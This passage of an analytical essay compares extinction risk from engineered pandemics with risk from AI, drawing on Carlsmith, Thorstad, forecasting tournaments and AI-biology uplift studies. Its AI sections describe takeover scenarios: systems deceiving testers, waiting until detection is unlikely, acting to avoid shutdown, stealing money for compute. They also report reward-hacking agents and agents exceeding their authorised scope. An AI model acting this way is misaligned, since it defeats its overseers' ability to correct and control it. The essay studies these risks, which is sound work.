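For accidents, the result is about 1 in 6,700, or 0.015%. If the chance of extreme lethality is 50% instead of 5%, the result also rises tenfold, to 0.15%. Changing any other row changes the result in the same proportion, so the total can be no more certain than its least certain factor. Historical records put some limits on how often accidents and attacks occur and how often outbreaks spread around the world. There is almost no evidence about the chance that the response fails or that there is no recovery, because no disease that kills most of those it infects has spread quickly around the world in modern times.

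Accidents and attacks need separate columns because a single average for each row would obscure the difference between them. The attack is 25 times less likely to begin than the accident, yet it contributes more than five times as much risk, because the attacker's intention raises all the later factors together. This conclusion depends on the 2% chance of such an attack. If the chance were 0.1%, the last column would come to 0.004%, about a quarter of the risk from accidents.

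Much of the disagreement about R_bio is therefore about whether anyone will have both the wish and the means to kill everybody. AI could change several rows at once, especially by giving more people the means.

### Why the likely disasters may not be the fatal ones

In the interview *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI Alignment over bio*, Bloom briefly argues that a pandemic is very unlikely to cause extinction. He studied computational biology and worked on proteins before he chose AI safety. He thinks that the more dangerous a pathogen is, the less likely any given process is to produce it. In his view, the likely disasters are something like COVID-19 but worse, and would not cause extinction. He considers disasters that could cause extinction improbable, at least in the near term.

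He supports this by considering attacks and accidents separately. An extinction-level attack requires a person or group who wants that outcome, has the necessary skill and overcomes obstacles that he considers very large, and each added assumption makes the scenario less probable. An accident requires no malice, and he finds it quite plausible that an engineered pathogen could escape from a laboratory and kill a huge number of people. But he asks why the pathogen would be harmful enough to kill everyone if nobody was trying to make it as harmful as possible. He says people discussing the risk tend to assume malice to explain the lethality, then fall back on accidents to avoid having to assume malice.

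Bloom also points out that a pathogen can't resist intelligently: "When humanity cured small pox, small pox didn't fight back". A hostile AI system might notice a plan to stop it and change its behaviour, whereas a virus can evolve resistance but can't anticipate a vaccine or look for people hiding from it.

The argument about accidents is the strongest of these. If it is right, the 5% for extreme lethality in the chain above should be far lower, and so should the illustrative 0.015%. The argument about malice is less conclusive, because a rare attacker can still account for most of the risk. The comparison with smallpox also leaves out the attacker, who can work against efforts to stop the disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would prevent 20% of deaths from ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk, because someone trying to cause extinction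 would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

The historical evidence on how rare such people are is mixed. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Some of its members had scientific training, and it tried and failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, like Ord, say that it wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad replies that the research record clearly shows this to be false. If he is right, Aum Shinrikyo is not an example of a capable group seeking extinction, which is a reason to lower the 2% in the table. States have had much greater means, but there is no evidence that any of them tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that a state could build one to deter its enemies. Thorstad doubts this because states can already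 deter enemies with nuclear weapons, which are easier to aim.

People with laboratory experience often stress how hard the work is. The Substack writer eurydicelives argues in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* that many obstacles in biology are physical, so knowledge alone can't remove them. The work has many steps, and several fail more than 10% of the time. If a project had 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, all of them would succeed at the first attempt only about 12% of the time. People can repeat a failed step, but doing so takes time and money and gives others more chances to notice. Multiplying these factors together, the writer arrives at a very low probability of success. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera reports that biosecurity professionals with decades of hands-on experience told her biological weapons are rare because they are difficult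 to make.

Both sources are more reassuring about individuals and small groups than about governments. A state can pay for repeated failures and has much less need to hide from the police. *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* accepts that a country could already use its own facilities to build and deploy a biological weapon. R_bio also covers the whole period, and a step that fails half the time today may be routine in 2080.

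The most sustained criticism comes from Thorstad, in several essays on biological risk that form part of a series about exaggerated estimates. He gives a dozen reasons to doubt that the risk is high, then examines the arguments that it is, including Ord's case for a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics. Ord cites rapid progress in biotechnology, laboratory escapes, the large Soviet weapons programme and the spread of biological techniques to more people. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but says that none of them shows how a pandemic could kill everyone or permanently end civilisation. The American government's assessment of risky virus research, for instance, covered outbreaks of up to 80 million deaths but not extinction. On the Soviet programme, he quotes a weapons expert who concluded that two decades of work never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

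Thorstad shows convincingly that Ord's published reasons don't lead to a figure as high as 1 in 30, but this doesn't show that the true figure is negligible. Some of the sceptical experts he quotes expect that any bioterrorist attack will most likely use an imperfect pathogen and crude methods, but a forecast of the most likely attack is little help in estimating how bad the worst attack in a century would be. A commenter also objected that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 can't settle how dangerous it will be in 2085. Thorstad would probably answer that people who expect it to become more dangerous have to give reasons, and that a low estimate is the sensible default until they do.

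### Deliberate design and mirror bacteria

The main reply to the argument from history is that someone designing a pathogen can aim for traits that evolution does not favour. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce, and one that kills its hosts too quickly may spread less. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no known disease combines the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality and resistance to treatment, though different diseases come close on each. They think this combination is unlikely to arise naturally, but that advances in biotechnology might allow people to create it.

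80,000 Hours supports this with the example of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. Natural enzymes carry out only a narrow range of reactions, but engineers have made enzymes that carry out new ones, and others that work better or withstand more heat than the natural versions. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy, agrees in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He rejects the saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist, because engineers in many fields have made things that surpass anything in nature.

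This reply removes a reason for confidence but doesn't provide a probability. Improving one property of an enzyme in a laboratory is much easier than getting several properties of a living pathogen to work together in billions of different people. Once a pathogen starts spreading, natural selection also acts on it again and might make it milder, although the pathogen could do enormous damage first.

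Mirror bacteria are a more specific answer to Bloom. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which mirror each other like a pair of gloves but are not interchangeable. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Human immune systems evolved to recognise molecules of the usual handedness, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria or break them down. The same could be true in many other animals and perhaps plants.

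Several laboratories had considered creating a mirror organism an interesting scientific goal, and the US National Science Foundation provided about $4 million for research on the idea. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about the danger and a detailed technical report. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a critical response on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the report's concern is limited to certain bacteria. Mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat, partly because a virus has to use its host's cell machinery, which has the wrong handedness for a mirror virus.

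Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 models and the 2019 study of natural extinction, runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy. In an August 2025 interview, he told Robert Wiblin that if someone released mirror bacteria tomorrow, the chance of a catastrophe would probably be more than 10%, though he wouldn't necessarily put it above 80%. He thinks small amounts might persist almost everywhere, in soil and in infected plants and animals, so that people would live as if they had no immune system, though he doesn't expect mirror bacteria to replace ordinary ones. He thinks antibiotics would not be enough, because people would need them every day for life and all current American production could cover only about 10% of the country's population.

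If this is right, the link that Bloom draws between lethality and malice would not hold for mirror bacteria. The danger would come from the organism's basic structure, so a well-meaning scientist could create it without trying to make anything harmful. The end of the chain of factors would also change, because survivors could not simply wait for the outbreak to pass. But Snyder-Beattie's range is conditional on a release. If there were a 0.5% chance this century that somebody made and released mirror bacteria, and a 30% chance that the release caused an existential catastrophe, the contribution to R_bio would be 0.15%. That is about ten times the power-law estimate for terrorism, but less than a tenth of the 2% from the 2008 survey. The public warning should have lowered the chance that a well-meaning laboratory makes mirror bacteria, but it may also have drawn the attention of someone with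 worse intentions.

Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a 1–3% chance that a biological disaster will wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive, roughly 70 to 200 times the 0.014% that he and Millett calculated for terrorism. The estimates are compatible because the earlier models deliberately left out future technology, while the new figure is a personal judgement that includes it. In the interview with Wiblin, he mentions decades of technical progress since the Soviet programme, the possibility that AI will let dozens of people do what once took thousands, and mirror bacteria. He doesn't show how he gets from these to 1–3%, so Thorstad's complaint about Ord applies here too.

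Snyder-Beattie has spent years on the subject and has probably seen more of the evidence than almost anyone who writes about it publicly. He also leads a funding programme that exists because of this risk, and people who think the risk is tiny are less likely to take such a job. His lower bound is still a reasonable value for a biologist to test her decision with, alongside the much lower results from the models.

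He is not pessimistic about defence. He agrees with Bloom that microbes can't plan, and he bases his strategy on this, since a pathogen has no way to get through a good mask or protect itself from disinfectant in the air. He is also less worried than many people about food. If every crop died at once, he says, the United States would have enough stored food, including animal feed, to last at least 18 months. If he is right about both, the values in the "failure of the response" and "no recovery" rows could be much lower, but only if someone prepares the equipment in advance.

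### Evidence that stays private

The steps in the chain that matter most are also the ones specialists are least willing to discuss. A convincing public account of how a pathogen could kill everyone would be an information hazard. Thorstad says he has struggled to get people who give high estimates to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. An outsider can't tell from their silence whether they are rightly withholding a strong argument or have a weak one that has escaped criticism.

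Bloom says that his conclusion depends on how far someone could push a pathogen towards maximum harm but, like those who disagree with him, he declines to go into detail. Readers therefore can't check his reasons for thinking the obstacles are large, or other people's reasons for thinking they are not.

When specialists say they have private reasons for concern, an outsider should raise her estimate of the risk only to the extent that they would be more likely to say this if the risk were high. Suppose a biologist gives a 10% chance to a high-risk view, on which R_bio is 3%, and a 90% chance to a low-risk view, on which it is 0.03%. Her average estimate is about 0.33%. If several specialists report private concerns, but would do so just as often in a low-risk world because caution is a professional habit, she should not change her estimate. If they would do so twice as often in a high-risk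 world, her odds on the high-risk view double from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%, and her average estimate rises to about 0.57%.

If ten specialists learned of a scenario from the same colleague, their agreement provides little more evidence than one specialist's opinion. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reached their conclusions independently, or when the conclusion goes against their interests. People who found the private evidence unconvincing may have left for other work, as Bloom did, so a survey of those who remain would tend to overstate how persuasive it is.

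The dispute over mirror bacteria has been easier to follow because the scientists who warned about them published their reasoning, and critics could respond to specific claims. The warning shows that at least one extreme biological scenario can withstand some public examination. It is weak evidence about the scenarios that remain private, since specialists may have published this one partly because explaining it helped to stop the research.

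A trained biologist is better placed than most outsiders to ask people on both sides whether confidential evidence changed their estimates, in which direction and by roughly how much, without asking them to describe a scenario. Bloom thinks someone who works on pandemics because of extinction risk could collect enough evidence to change their mind fairly quickly, and says he would very much like to know if he is wrong. Such conversations could easily move her estimate by more than the example above, in which R_bio rises from 0.33% to 0.57%. With an AI risk of 10%, even that modest change lowers the simple break-even ratio from about 31 to about 18.

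## The probability and timing of an AI catastrophe

No AI system has taken control of a country, so R_AI, the AI risk in the formula, has even less history behind it than the risk from engineered pathogens. People estimate it by breaking the catastrophe into steps, as in the chain of factors for a pandemic, or by asking forecasters for a probability. Estimates range from less than 0.5% to more than 75%. They differ partly because they use different dates and definitions, but much of the range comes from disagreement about what very capable AI systems would do.

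### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith works through such a chain in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. It covers only disasters in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070 because something is wrong with their objectives. It leaves out cases where people use AI to seize power for themselves.

The systems that worry him outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people. In the table, "advanced agents" means these systems. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

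| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
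| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises together give a 5% probability of an AI takeover, and he would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The 40% for the third premise reflects how developers train AI. They select systems that behave well when measured, without directly controlling or understanding those systems' objectives. But Carlsmith also thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might solve much of the problem, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults unless the system deceived its developers.

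He expects smaller failures to come before any trillion-dollar one, which would give people a chance to react, though they might not react well enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. One careless AI company could also pressure careful ones to take the same risks.

Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that an AI disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, would grow into a complete loss of human power. The estimate is not higher because damage on that scale is still far from the end of human control, and governments could ban some systems after a bad enough scare, much as countries have held back from human cloning.

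The last premise depends on values, although it sounds obvious. Someone could reject it because they think that AI systems would build a good future without us, or that losing future generations would not be bad. Carlsmith admits that he has not thought about this premise very much.

### What multiplication does to the answer

Small changes to the premises' probabilities compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith used low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he is thinking about.

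A common objection is that long chains of premises push estimates down. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. They also find it hard to assume fully that the earlier premises are true when judging the later ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a takeover needs three failures, each with a probability of 80% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. Each failure has an average probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 26%, because each failure is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the other failures more likely.

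Carlsmith's method avoids this error if he updates at each step, but nobody can be sure of having done so. He checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with only three premises, and again in terms of avoiding catastrophe. All the versions came out at about 5%, though he concedes that this proves little, since he was already used to thinking with the original six premises. He also points out that the product is a lower bound, because AI systems could take over even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

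In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares uses the three-premise version to show how much two people who take the risk seriously can disagree. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
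| Safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous agents cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | **4.6%** | **77%** |

The two totals differ by a factor of about 17. Disagreement about whether the technology arrives by 2070 accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and disagreement about the other two premises accounts for the remaining factor of about 13.

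Much of the remaining disagreement is about how suddenly an AI system could become dangerous. Soares thinks that a system with good enough reasoning could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He expects ability to increase suddenly, because a design that is 90% worked out does not have 90% of the effect of a finished one. Carlsmith replies that technologies often start out crude and improve. The first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to build one that could cross the Atlantic. He also finds it harder to describe a plausible AI takeover without exotic technology or unlimited hacking. A biologist is somewhat qualified to judge this dispute because, like the earlier one about pathogens, it is partly about how much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to do and how much in the physical work.

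A chain like this can also make a guess look more solid than it is. Carlsmith has a general sense that detailed visions of the future of this kind usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He adds that he talks about AI mostly with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for being worried about it. Using fewer premises would not help with either problem, and it could hide assumptions that a longer chain makes explicit.

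### An opponent that responds

Bloom remarks that smallpox did not fight back, and Carlsmith makes a similar point in his report about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or avoid the cleaners. An AI system that sought power would try to spread and avoid being stopped, and it might plan better than the people opposing it.

An AI system's ability to adapt matters for whether a very large disaster becomes a total one. A pandemic tends to run into more obstacles as it grows, because people isolate themselves and the last survivors may live in remote places. An AI system could study whatever was stopping it and change its approach. It could also behave well for years after its release and act only when the chance of being caught was low.

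An AI system's early successes could also make later ones easier. It could use stolen money to buy computing power and run more copies of itself, which could then earn or steal more money. In power-law models of biological attacks, the probability of a disaster falls steeply as its size increases. If this loop worked, that would not have to be true of AI disasters. An AI takeover also doesn't need to reach people in remote places, because it doesn't require their deaths.

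The loop has weak points. Carlsmith notes that chip factories cost billions of dollars, that some science needs laboratories and slow physical experiments, and that activity on this scale is hard to hide. Defenders would have their own AI systems, and several misaligned systems might interfere with each other. The asymmetry between AI and disease is also weaker when a determined group keeps releasing new pathogens than in natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

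### The sceptics' case

David Thorstad, who criticised Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, makes a related criticism of the argument about AI in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He examines the idea that agents with almost any goal will seek power because power is useful for almost anything. He accepts that power is useful but objects that this doesn't determine what an agent will do, because agents usually care about several things. More money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

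Even an agent that pursues power may want only a little. Most people work for a salary, and some would cheat for a larger one, but almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument that predicts catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments establish something much weaker.

The usual evidence for misalignment consists of training failures. In one case, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue in some form, but notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green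 tea would count as misaligned but would not be a threat. He wants a reason to expect the far more extreme misalignment that a takeover would require.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions much better than those early agents did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on the grounds that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that keeping one's options open, and therefore having power, is useful for most goals. Thorstad argues that these theorems also fail to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

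Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting total control is a good one, and Carlsmith partly anticipates it when he says that a misaligned system might still be unwilling to harm people directly. The GPT-4o test is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognise the right answer in a conversation, which a deceptive system could also do. Thorstad observes that a system planning to disempower humanity would hardly announce it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. Capable systems therefore sometimes exceed their authorised scope, although this is far from seeking permanent control over people.

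Thorstad does not offer an alternative to Carlsmith's probability. A reader who halved the probabilities of the third and fourth premises in response to his argument would get about 1.3%. Doubts like his can greatly reduce the AI estimate, but the break-even ratio may still be far from 1, because the same reader may also accept his case against high estimates of pandemic risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

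The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to ask the same people about both risks. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The other 80 were experts, whom the organisers recruited through academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

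The participants made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the others' forecasts and the most accurate predictions earned the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for the best written arguments.

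In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Bridget Williams explains that the organisers asked about biological catastrophe and extinction only in private surveys before and after the tournament, with no written reasons for the forecasts, to avoid information hazards. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven answered the second. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and Williams warns that the group does not represent the field.

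The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, with the pathogen figures from the second survey. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares them with Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. In the tournament, a catastrophe means that at least 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that the population falls below 5,000. Ord's figures run to 2120 and cover every kind of existential catastrophe.

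| | AI | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens | AI ÷ engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.8% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 12% | 3% | 0.85% | 4 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 38 |
| Extinction, domain experts | 3% | 1% | 0.01% | 3 |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 3 |

The last column is the simple break-even ratio if engineered pathogens are the only biological risk. The domain experts and Ord agree on a ratio of 3, although Ord's probabilities are about three times theirs. The superforecasters think both kinds of extinction are very unlikely, but their probability for pathogens is so much lower than for AI that their ratio is 38. A biologist who trusts the superforecasters should worry less about both dangers and, if extinction is what matters to her, lean more strongly towards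 AI.

However, the ratio of 38 is fragile, because the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was roughly ten times as high in the survey before the tournament, which would make the ratio about 4. The experts' ratio is weak for a different reason. It compares estimates from about 30 AI experts with estimates from seven biorisk experts, and each group may have overrated the danger it studies. All the tournament's ratios also leave out AI takeovers that people survive.

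Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is to cause extinction. For the superforecasters, the share is about 18% for AI and just over 1% for engineered pathogens, which fits the idea that an AI system, unlike a pathogen, can adapt. The experts' shares, 25% for AI and 33% for engineered pathogens, don't support that idea. But the final survey included only seven biorisk experts, so two or three different answers could have reversed that result.

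The forecasters' written arguments about AI raised many of the same points as Carlsmith and Soares. Doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt down people in remote places. Others answered that an AI system might act first to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need to live.

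A biologist who cares about deaths short of extinction can use the main tournament's forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of the population within five years, which would be several times deadlier than COVID-19. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median probability was 4% and the biorisk experts' was 10.25%. For natural pathogens, the medians were 3.63% and 8.14%. Both groups considered pandemics of this size far more likely than extinction.

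The organisers also asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide 100 new researchers among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. The question was about generalists who could do well in many fields, which does not describe a virologist well.

### How the forecasts have held up

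By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

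On climate technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred, and the experts were further off. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's members did better on average than a rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate.

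The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so the results don't favour either the worried or the unworried. Earlier evidence had suggested a lower risk. The superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the experts in the top fifth put it at 0.24%. But the superforecasters' advantage came mainly from predicting one another's answers, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

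Underestimating AI progress matters most for Carlsmith's first premise, but it might also affect the other estimates. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered this survey. If the pathogen estimates stayed the same, the break-even ratios would be 100 for the superforecasters and 6 for the experts. But the pathogen estimates would probably change too, since artificial general intelligence could also affect the risk of a pandemic.

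### When it might happen

Forecasts from 2026 put highly capable AI anywhere from about two years away to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end of that range. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four to four and a half months, which is six- to eightfold growth each year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. This target deserves less weight than an independent forecast because it is a company's goal for its own product.

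In July 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a somewhat later date, October 2032, for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much later one. Its median expert puts an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

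These forecasts differ less than their dates suggest, because they describe different achievements. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate much of AI research years before it met that standard, and Carlsmith's first premise requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Some specialists are unconvinced that current methods will reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to it, according to a September 2026 article in the French publication *Alliancy*.

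Earlier arrival of advanced agents has a limited direct effect on Carlsmith's estimate. If they were certain to exist by 2070, with his other premises unchanged, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. The indirect effect could be larger, because fast progress leaves less time to learn from small failures and fix them. Soares, whose estimate is much higher, says he would be far more hopeful if artificial general intelligence came after 2070.

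The timing of a catastrophe also determines which years of a career matter. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters placed more than 90% of the AI extinction risk through 2100 in the years after 2050, and the domain experts placed about 60% there. A graduate who is 25 in 2026 will be 49 in 2050, halfway through her career. If the Metaculus forecast is right, she will be 31 when the first general AI system arrives, and a few years of retraining would take up much of the time before then.

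## How AI changes the risk of a pandemic

AI could help someone make a pathogen or help others stop one, so R_bio depends on how AI develops. Suppose the AI risk is 10%, and the pandemic risk would be 1% if AI helped neither attackers nor defenders. The simple break-even ratio is then 10. If AI-assisted misuse adds two percentage points to the pandemic risk, R_bio rises to 3% and the ratio falls to 3.3, even though an AI takeover is no less likely.

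An estimate of pandemic risk needs adjusting for AI only if it doesn't already include AI's effect. Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% already includes it, unlike the power-law models, so raising that figure to allow for AI would count the same danger twice.

### Which steps AI could change

Two kinds of AI matter for pandemic risk. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer questions and help people solve problems. Biological design tools predict how proteins fold or propose new genetic sequences. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026), the design tools are hard for an untrained person to use. Richard Moulange expects this to change within a few years, as AI agents learn to run the tools for people and explain the results in plain language.

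Between them, these systems could affect every factor in the chain that leads to extinction.

| Factor | How AI could raise it | How AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Expert advice for more people; more risky research | Better screening of DNA orders and customers |
| Worldwide spread | Help with designing a pathogen or planning an attack | Earlier detection |
| Extreme lethality | Help with design | Little direct effect |
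| Failure of the response | Pathogens that existing defences miss | Faster vaccines and treatments |
| No recovery | A hostile AI system that hinders survivors | Help with restoring food, power and medicine |

The evidence on design is recent. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Moulange describes an experiment with Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many organisms. The model produced new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, the most unusual of which differed by about 7% from anything known in nature. Some of the viruses worked in the laboratory, and worked better than the best natural ones. In another study, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign a known toxin, and the screening systems of DNA-synthesis companies failed to flag the altered versions. The researchers never made these versions, so the only evidence that they would work comes from software. A toxin also doesn't spread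 from person to person, and altering a whole virus without breaking it would be much harder.

On the defensive side, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the announcement, says the lab will use AI to detect threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The lab is too new to have results, but it has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing power and access to models.

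### What AI systems know about virology

For years, the usual reassurance about bioterrorism was that it requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists gain through experience and can't get from books. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, created the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how much of this knowledge AI systems have. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with a picture, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong. To get a question right, a person or model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

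Moulange says that expert virologists scored 22% on questions from their own specialties, the best teams of experts scored about 40%, and the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% by May 2026, level with teams of top virologists. The two accounts differ on how well teams score, but in both, the models score far higher than individual experts.

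Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Reflection, an AI company, tested 13 of these "open-weight" models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best model scored 56.4% on the text-only questions in a newer version of the virology test, compared with 21.1% for experts. All 13 models beat the expert benchmark of 31% on a separate test about human pathogens. A company can monitor a chatbot that runs on its own computers and tighten its safeguards, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied.

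High scores on biology benchmarks don't show that a model can help someone succeed in a laboratory, and some benchmarks have become too easy to measure progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information, but that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

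### What happened when novices used AI

Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it. The best evidence on uplift in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The AI models had their safety filters switched off, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

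Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI users did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

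The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect from 2025 models than against a moderate one. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and superforecasters had expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and how much the models would help.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the American research organisation RAND, suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. It examines one task in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis implied that 56 AI users had completed this stage correctly, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had. Of those 29, 12 (41%) went on to succeed, compared with the 21%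 that the original count would suggest. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the other participants, so a new trial might find more uplift. But the 41% may be too optimistic for novices in general, because the people who spotted or avoided the bad advice were probably more capable than the rest.

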